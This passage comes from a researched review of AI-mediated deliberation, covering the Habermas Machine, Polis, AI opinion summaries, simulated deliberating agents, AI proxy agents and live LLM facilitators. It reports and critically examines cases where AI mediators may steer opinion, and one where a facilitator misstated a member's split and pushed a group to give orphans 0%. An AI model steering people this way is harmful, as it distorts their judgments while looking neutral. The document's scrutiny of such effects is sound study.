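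Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine simply wrote down the majority's view by giving each text a position score. They used a sentence encoder, a language model that converts a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. They encoded a "yes" answer and a "no" answer to each question, drew a line between the two, and measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along it. Then they looked for the weighted average of the members' scores that best reproduced the statement's score.

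In the initial statements, the minority's opinions had a total weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the group (29%). After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than that share. If every majority opinion scored +1 and every minority opinion −1, the initial statement would score +0.42 and the revised one +0.28. Tessler and colleagues infer that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves toward the minority's view.

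The scores are a rough measure. The scores of participants' written opinions accounted for only 41% of the variation in their own ratings of the question. A statement can also fall at a fair midpoint between yes and no but leave out the minority's best argument, as the speed-limit statement did by omitting road deaths.

Statements moved toward the minority while people moved toward the majority, and these two findings can be reconciled. A statement at +0.28 is a compromise, but it is still on the majority's side. If everyone moved partway toward it, members of the majority would agree less strongly without changing sides, while the more lukewarm dissenters would switch sides, so the agreement index would rise. This would happen whether people moved because they found good reasons in the statement or because they learned from it where the middle of the group was.

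### The virtual citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes citizens' assemblies, had selected them to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks. The agreement index rose here as well, so the main result is unlikely to have depended on the kind of people who sign up for online studies.

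All the groups in the assembly discussed the same nine questions, so Tessler and colleagues could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
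| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not move at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The retirement age and the value of the internet were not among the five either. In a February 2025 talk, Tessler said that entrenched issues had stayed largely unaffected (reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, 2025).

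These analyses were exploratory, and with nine questions a few shifts could appear by chance. The results for prisons and asylum are strong enough to remain after a correction for this. Tessler and colleagues describe the evidence for the other three as more marginal.

Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, and each question took about 15 minutes. A 15-point swing on prisons in that time, with no outside information except whatever the machine supplied, could reflect good deliberation or a problem with the process. Tessler and colleagues present the groups' shift in a common direction as the kind of result Habermas's theory predicts, in which people who deliberate freely arrive at a common stance. But the groups also shared a mediator, and a biased mediator would have moved them in a common direction too.

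The political direction of the shifts doesn't establish why opinions moved. Four of the five shifts were left-leaning by British standards, and the one on national pride was not. All five were toward agreeing with the position as worded, so a machine that tended to write affirmative statements could have produced them.

### Could the machine's own leanings explain the shifts?

The 2024 article's summary states that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The evidence for this is two correlations that did not differ significantly from zero.

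In one test on the main cohorts, Tessler and colleagues calculated what fraction of the group statements each group saw fell on the majority's side of that group's median opinion, and checked whether groups with a higher fraction moved further toward the majority. The estimated slope was 0.058 (standard error 0.07). In the assembly, they ran the same test for the "agree" side of each question, and the slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07).

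The true slopes could still be above zero, even though neither estimate differs significantly from it. The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is −0.08 to 0.20 for the majority test and −0.03 to 0.25 for the assembly. The article describes both quantities in the assembly test as proportions. If the slope is in those units, the share of members switching to agreement would be between 1 percentage point lower and 12 points higher in a group whose statements all fell on the agree side than in one whose statements were evenly balanced. The upper end is as large as the whole shift on asylum and larger than the shifts on the minimum wage and net zero. Errors in the position scores also tend to pull such a slope toward zero, so the true relationship could be steeper than the estimate.

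More data would narrow the range, but it would not fix a deeper problem with the test. Write the relationship as

$$\Delta_g = a + b\,x_g + e_g$$

where $\Delta_g$ is how far group $g$ moved toward agreeing, $x_g$ is the fraction of its statements on the agree side, and $e_g$ is noise. The test estimates $b$, which depends only on differences between groups. A push that every group receives equally goes into the constant $a$, and $b$ comes out the same whether that push is zero or huge.

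If three groups discussing prisons had 40%, 60% and 80% of their statements on the agree side, and support for reducing prisoner numbers rose by 15 points in each, the slope of opinion change against the share of agree-side statements would be zero. Yet a slant common to all the statements could have caused the entire rise. For example, every statement might have focused on rehabilitation and left out deterrence because the model tended to frame prisons that way. The finding to be explained is that separate groups moved in the same direction, and the test discards the movement they share.

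A statement can also be slanted in a way that a scale from yes to no doesn't capture. The LessWrong explainer describes a session on compulsory voting in which the machine proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had suggested. Four of the five ended up against fining people who don't vote. The idea may have been good, and a human mediator might have offered it too, but it came from the model, and a position score would show only that the statement leaned against compulsion. The explainer calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc". In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues themselves call the measure imperfect, because common ground often involves new ideas that no blend of the initial opinions contains.

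Tessler and colleagues also slip in interpreting the majority test. They reason that if the number of majority-leaning statements made no difference, any movement in opinion must have come from what the statements said and not from mere exposure to the majority's view. That may be right, but the machine wrote the statements, so it could still have steered people.

None of this shows that the machine was biased. Its statements fell within the range of the group's own opinions 96% of the time, so it was not drawing groups toward an outside position. The 2026 follow-up describes the result more cautiously, and accurately, as "no statistical relationship" between bias in the statements and changes in belief. At the February 2025 talk, Bakker and Tessler acknowledged that a system like theirs could unintentionally favor some viewpoints and that this might be hard to detect.

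### Which of the five checks the study ran

The most direct test for steering would compare mediators with different slants, which Tessler and colleagues did not do. They compared their system with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but according to the LessWrong explainer only on how well each predicted participants' rankings, so no group deliberated with Gemini as its mediator. The human mediators presumably had different leanings, so comparing the direction in which each one's group moved would have been informative, but the article reports only how much the groups converged.

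There is also no evidence on whether the changes lasted. Participants gave their before and after ratings in the same session. The assembly met for three consecutive weeks, so the organizers could easily have repeated the first week's questions in the third, but the article reports no such follow-up.

The procedure also never presented anyone with the best opposing case. Participants had to find objections themselves when they criticized the group statement, but people are better at finding objections to views they dislike than to views they hold. Nobody planted errors to test what happens when the machine is wrong. Tessler and colleagues say that the system does no fact-checking and that ill-informed opinions may lead to ill-informed statements.

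The study included a partial comparison with people who had no AI. The 372 people who only read one another's opinions control for learning what others think, but not for time spent, writing critiques or talking.

### Participants who never spoke to each other

Some critics think more experiments of this kind would miss the point because the participants did not deliberate. Sætra (2024), in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), imagines people in separate pods, each interacting only with the machine. On this view, the machine removes friction that deliberation needs, since disagreement and emotional reactions help people understand which values are at stake. The Habermas Machine study also did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. The machine may have produced wording they could agree on without resolving the underlying conflict.

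Tessler and colleagues conceded part of this in 2024, noting that private mediation gives up nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships. They argued that it also removes social pressure and stops confident speakers from dominating. At the 2025 talk, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested hybrids that keep some traditional discussion. The 2026 follow-up cites Sætra and grants that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent, but says that whether a good proposal needs them is an open empirical question. It adds that a face-to-face meeting benefits the few who attend, while a policy may affect millions who could never have attended.

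They also cite surveys in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. The lack of felt pressure is weak evidence that participants weren't steered, since subtle steering would not feel like pressure.

Reflective judgment, as defined here, requires people to weigh objections, not to like each other, so a lack of empathy is not automatically a failure. Conversation also gets objections answered. If one person says that lower speed limits save lives, another has to reply, and the first can press the point. The machine's revised text may accommodate a member's critique, but nobody has to explain why the critique is mistaken or admit that it is right.

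Sætra also worries that people may scrutinize a statement less if they assume that a machine is neutral, with no stake in the matter. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, and outside raters thought the machine's statements less likely than the human ones to reflect the writer's own opinion. An experimenter could test the worry by showing people identical statements labeled as human or machine work and seeing whether they object less to those labeled as machine work. Sætra suggests research along these lines, and it would be inexpensive.

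### Agreement as the target

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that because the machine is designed to produce statements people will agree with, a session cannot end with the discovery that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. The machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. On this account, participants change their minds because of an algorithm's prediction of what they will find acceptable rather than an exchange of arguments. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the result "deliberation without citizens".

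The 2024 reply was that endorsement can reflect a settled disagreement. The 2026 follow-up goes further by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. It says a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". It also treats the machine's outputs as proposals that participants can reject, which answers Palomo Hernández's charge that the system presents its final statement as closed to further debate. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight disagreement.

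However, a different prompt would change only how the statements are drafted. The simulated election would still favor statements that participants are predicted to agree with. A statement that frankly described a disagreement could win, but the system has no particular tendency to select one.

Arguments may have played some part in the changes of opinion. Participants usually gave reasons along with their opinions, the machine included some of those reasons in its statements, and a reason can persuade someone who reads it in a machine's paraphrase.

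Still, one of the study's results favors Palomo Hernández more than the article acknowledges. The people who read one another's opinions had all the reasons, in full and in the original words, and they did not converge. If reasons brought the other groups together, they should have brought the unmediated groups together as well. A good summary may make reasons easier to compare than five separate paragraphs do. The unmediated readers may also have changed their minds in different directions, which the agreement index would not show. The remaining possibility is that people converged because they had a single text in front of them with the group's name on it. Asking participants afterward to state the best argument they had heard for each side, and which one had moved them, would help separate these explanations.

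### What Habermas meant by agreement

Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's name rests on a misunderstanding of what Habermas said about agreement. In a 2022 article, Habermas described consensus as "unattainable". He asked participants to be oriented toward agreement, meaning that they argue to convince each other and are open to being convinced, instead of simply trying to get their way. A discussion can meet this condition and still end in disagreement. Its conclusions remain fallible, and everything about it, including the procedure, is open to challenge.

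Participants could not challenge the machine's procedure in this way. They could criticize a statement but not the question, and the questions came from a language model. Tessler and colleagues gave Chinchilla 175 examples, had it generate 10,000 questions, and cut these to about 5,500, removing any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this let a model and a few researchers set the political agenda, but accepts that it is a feature of the experiments and that a group could choose its own questions when using the machine.

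Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is friendlier to the project and thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but questions the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. As Zaghouani (2026) summarizes the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy to reach a position through their own communication. Zaghouani concludes that participants should be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them. The Habermas Machine's critique stage partly allows this, since members can object to the text, but they can't see which opinions produced which sentence. Tessler and colleagues (2026) propose a related feature that would display the machine's predictions about each person's preferences and let that person correct them.

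Habermas rejected the association. In April 2025 he told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) also reports that DeepMind used the name without his approval. DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. Habermas died in 2026, as Nicholls records in *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)* (2026).

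A procedure could fail Habermas's standard and still help people think, so whether the Habermas Machine deserves its name has no bearing on whether its participants judged better. Reber argues in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse* that innovations of this kind resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation. That is a fair description of a process that takes in private opinions and produces a ranked text. The criticism matters less for AI training than for democracy, because a survey that collects people's reasons and lets them correct the summary would still give a developer much more information than a rater's click.

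## Summaries of opinion groups, and who is missing from them

A mediator can quote every participant in a group of five, but a consultation with thousands has to summarize their views, and the method of summarizing determines whose views are included. Polis, an open-source website first developed in 2012, uses votes and statistics to do this, and originally used no language model. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) lists governments in Taiwan, Finland and the Netherlands among its users, as well as Anthropic, which used it with roughly a thousand American adults to draft principles for a language model.

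### From votes to opinion groups

In the procedure that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis*, an organizer poses an open question and supplies some short statements to start with. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, but they can write a new one for others to vote on.

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, where agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells are empty because few people vote on everything. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops people who voted fewer than seven times. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two main directions along which people's votes differ. These become the axes of a map on which people who vote alike land near each other. A clustering algorithm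 divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups tightest and best separated.

In 2015, Taiwanese organizers used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 voted often enough to stay in the analysis. The map's first axis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second accounted for 6% and seemed to track attitudes to regulation. The other 72%, some of which is surely noise, had no influence on the groups, so people who shared a view unrelated to either axis could not have appeared as a group.

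### The score for agreement across groups

Polis looks for statements that every group tends to support. For a statement $s$, the score is

$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{a_g + 1}{n_g + 2}$$

where $a_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed and $n_g$ is the number in that group who voted on the statement, including those who passed. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. As The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when there are no votes yet. Suppose there are two groups of 100 and everyone votes:

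| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0.36 |
| B | 95 | 30 | 125 | 0.29 |
| C | 95 | 45 | 140 | 0.42 |

Statement A outranks B, although fewer people agreed with it, because B's total comes from one group. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, designed the score to prevent a tyranny of the majority, and a small group that is united against a statement can keep it from ranking high. The protection is weaker when only part of a group is opposed, so Statement C ranks first even though most of group 2 did not agree with it.

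The score also depends heavily on how the software divides participants into groups. If 70 members of a group of 100 support a statement and 30 oppose it, the group contributes a factor of 0.70. If the software treats the 30 opponents as a separate group, the two groups together contribute a factor of 0.03. The same 30 people, casting the same votes, can therefore block the statement only if the software puts them in their own group.

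Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations and found that these group boundaries depend partly on timing. Polis recalculates the groups as votes arrive, and each calculation starts from the result of the last one. Nobody can reproduce the reported groups from the published votes because the intermediate results are no longer available. When Gelauff clustered the final votes afresh, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff notes that the new numbers aren't necessarily better, but the differences make a finding such as "the public split into two camps" less reliable than it sounds.

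### Who drops out before anyone writes a summary

About a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few people returned for a second, so most of this quarter never reached the map. Moderators rejected nearly half of the statements participants submitted. More than half of the submitted statements were never seen by another voter, largely because of a few huge conversations. In a typical conversation, other people saw almost 90% of the statements.

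The order in which Polis shows statements matters too. Its formula favors statements that are new, that divide the map or that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of an equally divisive one everyone disagreed with. If the first few voters come from the majority, a minority's statement may rarely reach the people who would have supported it. A software bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, which might let researchers measure its effect.

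Participants vote quickly. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, or one every eight or nine seconds. People encounter statements they would not have thought of, but Polis gives them no reason to stop and weigh one. Polis is good at finding where quick votes agree across opinion groups, which is useful but doesn't show what people would think after discussion.

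### What a language model adds

A map and a ranked list of statements still need explaining. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that a successful Polis conversation took dozens of hours of expert analysis, mostly to write a report on what each group believed. They asked Anthropic's model Claude to sort comments from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, into topics. The topics matched what they expected from their own reading. The model could process only a batch of comments at a time, a limit that mostly no longer applies to newer models.

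Describing what a group thinks is riskier than naming a topic. In the Uber conversation, the anti-Uber group's most characteristic statements concerned public safety, lax regulation, unfair competition and a lack of transparency. A summary that mentioned only unfair competition would make the group look like a taxi lobby. A summary could also misrepresent the group by conflating similar statements. Members tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi service could improve. A model that treated these claims as paraphrases would wrongly report that members thought drivers had bad manners.

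Merging positions is harder to spot. Both camps wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber already had enough of it, and a summary that reports consensus on regulation hides that dispute. Merging can also overstate support. If 60% of a group agrees that drivers need insurance and 60% agrees that flexible work is valuable, as few as 20% may agree with both. A summary saying that the group "wants flexible work with proper insurance" then reports a combined position that nobody voted on and most members might reject.

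In Polis, this is straightforward to remedy by showing participants the model's sentences and letting them vote on them, as Small and colleagues recommend in their 2023 paper. Most consultations collect free text instead, so there are no votes to check a summary against.

### Do people recognize their view in the summary?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests AI summaries of written opinions. The researchers wrote ten questions on technology, social media and public policy, and collected 300 opinions on each from Americans. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized batches of different sizes, producing 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether it would suit policymaking. They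 also compared it with a second summary.

These raters came from a separate pool, so the models had not been given their opinions. Their ratings show whether a summary of some Americans' views also covers another American's view. That is a reasonable test for a public consultation, but it can't show whether the summary accurately represents the people who contributed to it.

The researchers used the ratings to train a small judge model that reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's scores. Its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with people's actual judgments, compared with roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested. They then used the judge to score summaries by 18 models. The best, GPT-5 Mini, averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst, a tiny version of the open-weight model Qwen3, averaged 0.55. Scores improved as models received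 more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

The narrow spread might mean that summarizing opinions is easy, or that the judge's scores don't reflect much of what separates a good summary from a bad one. The researchers compared the judge's ranking of five models with people's ranking, and the rank correlation for representativeness was 0.60. A random ordering of five models would match that well about one time in six.

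### Two kinds of minority

For the study's main finding, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They then had the judge compare how well the summaries represented minority and other opinions. They defined minorities in two ways. First, they included people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Second, they used software to find opinions that were unlike others in meaning, even among people who took the same side or discussed the same topic.

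| Minority | Shortfall on tariffs | Shortfall on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt in the minority | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions unusual in meaning | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the difference was at most 0.002. The shortfalls look small partly because the judge's scale covers eight rating points to accommodate the comparisons. A gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale that people used, and slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst models.

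The people who felt they were in the minority and the people who gave unusual answers overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority on tariffs had written that they were unsure of the effects and wanted more data, a view many others shared. Among those who gave unusual answers, one person thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha.

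Leaving out the kombucha is a normal part of summarizing, but leaving out an unusual reason for or against a tariff is more serious, because a reader who never sees the reason can't weigh it. A single average for all the unusual opinions mixes these cases together. Neither definition isolates the people on the losing side of the tariff question, who are the minority politicians would most likely ask about.

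Another difficulty is that these minority scores all came from the AI judge, not from people. The judge learned from 3,600 rated examples, and it may be worse at recognizing an unusual or hesitant opinion when a summary does include it. The random split doesn't rule this out, since randomly chosen opinions are no more unusual than the rest. The finding is plausible, and the Habermas Machine's first drafts, which gave minorities only about their numerical weight, suggest that better coverage takes deliberate effort. But researchers should ask a few hundred people in each minority directly how well the summaries represent their opinions.

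### Checking a summary of a thousand opinions

Suppose 1,000 people each write 65 words, the average in the Habermas Machine study. One person would need four or five hours to read them all, and would still have to notice what the summary omits. Asking a random 100 contributors whether the summary represents them is quicker but can miss small groups. If ten of the 1,000 share an objection that the summary omits, there is about a 35% chance that the sample includes none of them. Asking all 1,000 avoids this problem, but someone then has to read their complaints.

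Another approach is to combine opinions in stages. Groups of ten people could each produce a summary, then every ten summaries could be combined into another, until one remains. A thousand opinions would need 111 summaries, each short enough to compare with its ten sources in a few minutes. Every contributor could check their own group's summary and object before it was combined with others.

Summarizing in stages makes errors easier to find but gives them more chances to occur. If each of three stages has a 90% chance of preserving an objection, the objection has a 73% chance of surviving all three. Deciding by majority at each stage would be worse. If 125 people are divided into groups of five, and the groups into clusters of five, a view can win with the support of three members in each of three groups in each of three clusters, which is 27 people, or 22%. A view held by one person in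 every group would disappear in the first round, although a fifth of the participants share it.

So it matters who goes in which group. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, describe a method used in Winterthur, Switzerland, where a randomly selected committee of 35 citizens allocated 381,500 francs to cultural projects. Members first voted on the projects online. An algorithm placed the members on a map like the one in Polis and divided it into slices, so that people with similar votes met first, in groups of six or seven, before moving to mixed groups. Meeting allies first gives people with a niche interest time to work out their case before a larger group can dismiss it. It also risks hardening their views, which the mixed round is meant to counter. This one case shows that the method is workable, but not that niche interests fare better under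 it.

### Replacing the participants with models

Replacing the participants with models would be even cheaper. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this against 100 real discussions of a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about vowels and numbers. Shao gave each AI agent one participant's pre-discussion answer, let the agents talk, and compared how often the members of real and simulated groups all ended with the same answer.

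The share of human groups that reached full consensus depends on how one counts the fifth of participants who never posted a message. It was 24% when silent participants' last recorded answers counted and 57% when only active members' answers did. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, it was 51%. Agents standing in for those groups reached full consensus 85% of the time in a model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode, or 34 and 44 points more often than the people did. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results. The originally planned comparison gave larger gaps, and another, based on the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, gave nearly identical ones.

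The agents' agreement was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model couldn't recognize the famous puzzle, the reasoning agents agreed in 99% of groups and were wrong in 74%. In chat mode on the original puzzle, agents that couldn't see one another's messages agreed in 31% of groups. When they could see the messages, agreement rose to 87%, and agreement on a wrong answer rose from 5% to 32%.

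Subtracting 40 points or so from simulated consensus probably wouldn't correct for this, because the error seems to change direction with the subject. When Shao simulated 20 students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents kept to their assigned opinions more than the students kept to theirs. That sample is tiny, but Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found something similar in 1,320 simulated discussions of topics from real citizens' assemblies. Groups of five agents started with about a third of the diversity of human groups, measured by how far apart their survey answers were. The human groups' answers then converged, while the agents' answers stayed as far apart as before or diverged slightly.

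Flechtner also gave agents personas built from clusters of real participants' answers. This raised the starting diversity well above the human level, but the agents' opinions still changed differently from people's. In the human assemblies, agreement about policies rose more than agreement about the underlying considerations, while among the agents only agreement about considerations rose. This was a pilot with 60 discussions, and other personas might do better, but it suggests that supplying the missing opinions is not enough to reproduce how people revise them.

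### Sending an AI representative

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for real users, who don't have to be present. An agent interviews each user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals it looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it has enough information about. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, determines the winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its actions to review.

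Agents wrote more similar opinions when they used only their notes than when they wrote after a user interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who completed one may already have had unusual views. Even so, the identical openings seem much more likely to reflect the model's writing habits than the users' views.

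Users are supposed to catch such problems by editing, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied, but so many opinions were nearly identical that it seems more likely most of these users never looked. Correcting an agent's notes affects only future discussions. To change opinions the agent has already submitted, the user has to find and edit each one, which takes longer if the agent has been more active.

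## A live AI facilitator in a charity allocation experiment

The systems described so far work from opinions people have already written or votes they have cast. An AI facilitator takes part in the conversation itself, so it can influence who speaks, which proposals get attention and when the group treats the matter as settled. Parisi, Thain and colleagues tested such facilitators in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), with 879 participants who decided how to divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities.

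### Five minutes to split a budget

Participants worked in groups of three, by text chat, under animal names such as Lion and Goose. Each group did three rounds, with three charities in each. Members first divided a budget among the charities privately, then talked for five minutes, then privately divided it again. The researchers told them that groups whose members ended up with more similar divisions would have more weight in the final payout.

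The first study (204 people) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three are small, fast models from 2025, and all had the same brief instruction to help the group agree on an exact split.

The second study (675 people) used only Gemini. Each group had one round with no facilitator as a control, one with a summarizer and one with a "principles-based" facilitator, in random order. The summarizer recapped people's views and pointed out where they overlapped. The principles-based facilitator watched for six problems, such as one member staying quiet or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and responded with a suitable question or prompt. Both had instructions to stay neutral and not introduce their own ideas. The control rounds were just as long, so extra time can't explain any difference between the conditions.

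### How the consensus score works

Parisi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares how far apart the members are on each charity with how far apart all nine of the group's numbers are, regardless of charity. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 100. Identical allocations score 100, and a score of 25 means that members agree no better than if someone had shuffled their numbers among the charities.

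Because the score is relative, it understates agreement in groups that favor even splits. Three people who choose 35/35/30, 35/30/35 and 30/35/35 are never more than five points apart on any charity, but they score 0, the same as three people who each give everything to a different charity. This doesn't seem to have affected the main result, because the conditions were also close on a simpler measure of how far members' allocations moved toward each other.

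### Little room for more agreement

| Second study, average per round | No facilitator | Summarizer | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Unevenness of participation (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
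| Reasoning words per person | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.68 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. If one treats the rounds as independent, the 95% range for the summarizer's advantage over no facilitator is roughly −3 to +9 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The task also made any benefit from the facilitator hard to detect. The median score after an unaided discussion was 100, so at least half of those groups reached complete agreement. Participants had no conflicting interests and all saw the same information about the charities, so the facilitator had little to draw out.

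Facilitation might matter more in a hidden-profile task, where members hold different facts and must pool them to identify the best option. Two experiments with such tasks, which have a correct answer, had different results. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Groups with an AI facilitator brought up about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups. But only 23% of the facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose among job candidates. Everyone picked the right candidate in 32.6% of unaided groups and 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator that was not given the answer.

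The facilitator that helped posted only when it judged a message useful and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be agreeing too fast, while the other posted every 90 seconds. The tasks also differed. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best job candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so a group that had pooled its facts only had to count those ratings. Choosing a city required more judgment, as does dividing money between charities for orphans and oceans. The success with job candidates may therefore not carry over to moral questions.

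### Why people preferred the facilitator

At the end of the second study, participants preferred a facilitated round significantly more often than chance would predict, though the preference was far from universal. In 239 comments, people who preferred the unaided round explained that their group already agreed. No single reason for preferring either facilitator was given as often.

The preference is hard to reconcile with the ratings people gave right after each round. Satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, and people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one.

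In the first study, participants preferred the models that wrote more. Gemini and GPT wrote over 500 words per round, about five times as much as the three people combined, while Haiku wrote 226. Participants also rated Gemini and GPT as making the discussion more productive, although average consensus rose most with Haiku and least with GPT. People may have taken the amount of text as a sign of useful work.

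Alsobay and colleagues found that people tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just experienced, including no facilitation. Participants in the charity study had at least tried the alternatives, but some of their preference could still come from novelty, as Parisi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Feeling included and taking part

People who preferred a facilitator often cited inclusion as a reason. It came up in 90 comments from those who favored the summarizer and 106 from those who favored the principles-based facilitator, but not in comments from those who preferred the unaided round. Yet group members did not contribute more evenly with a facilitator, and groups sent about one fewer message per round.

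Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which may be a little strong. Message counts don't show whose proposals the group took seriously, and a quiet member might change the outcome with one message after the facilitator asks for their view. The evidence that people felt included may also be weak, since it comes only from their explanations of a preference they had just stated, and Wu's raters readily justified choices they had never made. The article also reports greater trust in the process under facilitation, but the questionnaire had no item on trust.

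Facilitation can also increase participation without making members feel more able to contribute. In the experiment on choosing a city, every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 39% of unaided groups, but members' ratings of their own ability to contribute did not differ significantly. How included people feel is therefore a poor guide to how much they took part, even when facilitation works.

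People's impressions of how hard they thought may be just as unreliable. Those who preferred the principles-based facilitator often praised its questions, and one said that they "prompted us to think deeper". But participants used words such as "because", "think" and "why" about as often with this facilitator as without one. This count is crude, since it includes every "so", even those unrelated to reasoning, and misses reasoning that people didn't type. Still, it is the study's most direct measure of reasoning that doesn't rely on people's impressions.

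### One charity received less

Parisi and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis of where the money went. Final allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizer. The larger drop is about a sixth of an equal share (33.3%). If every group counted equally, it would have cost the charity about $130 of the $7,200.

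Their proposed explanation is that facilitators repeat the splits members suggest, including unusual ones, which turns them into anchors, numbers that pull later judgments toward them. Their example is a Gemini round from the first study, about two animal charities and one that houses orphans, which the group finished in under three minutes. A member called Bear had given the animal charities 40% each and the orphans 20%. Alligator had split everything evenly between the animal charities, but added "I can definitely change". Badger favored the animals without giving a figure. The facilitator restated Alligator's split as leaving the orphans with 0%, and Bear offered to go along with it. The facilitator then proposed 50/50/0 to the group and repeated it in three more messages as the members accepted one by one.

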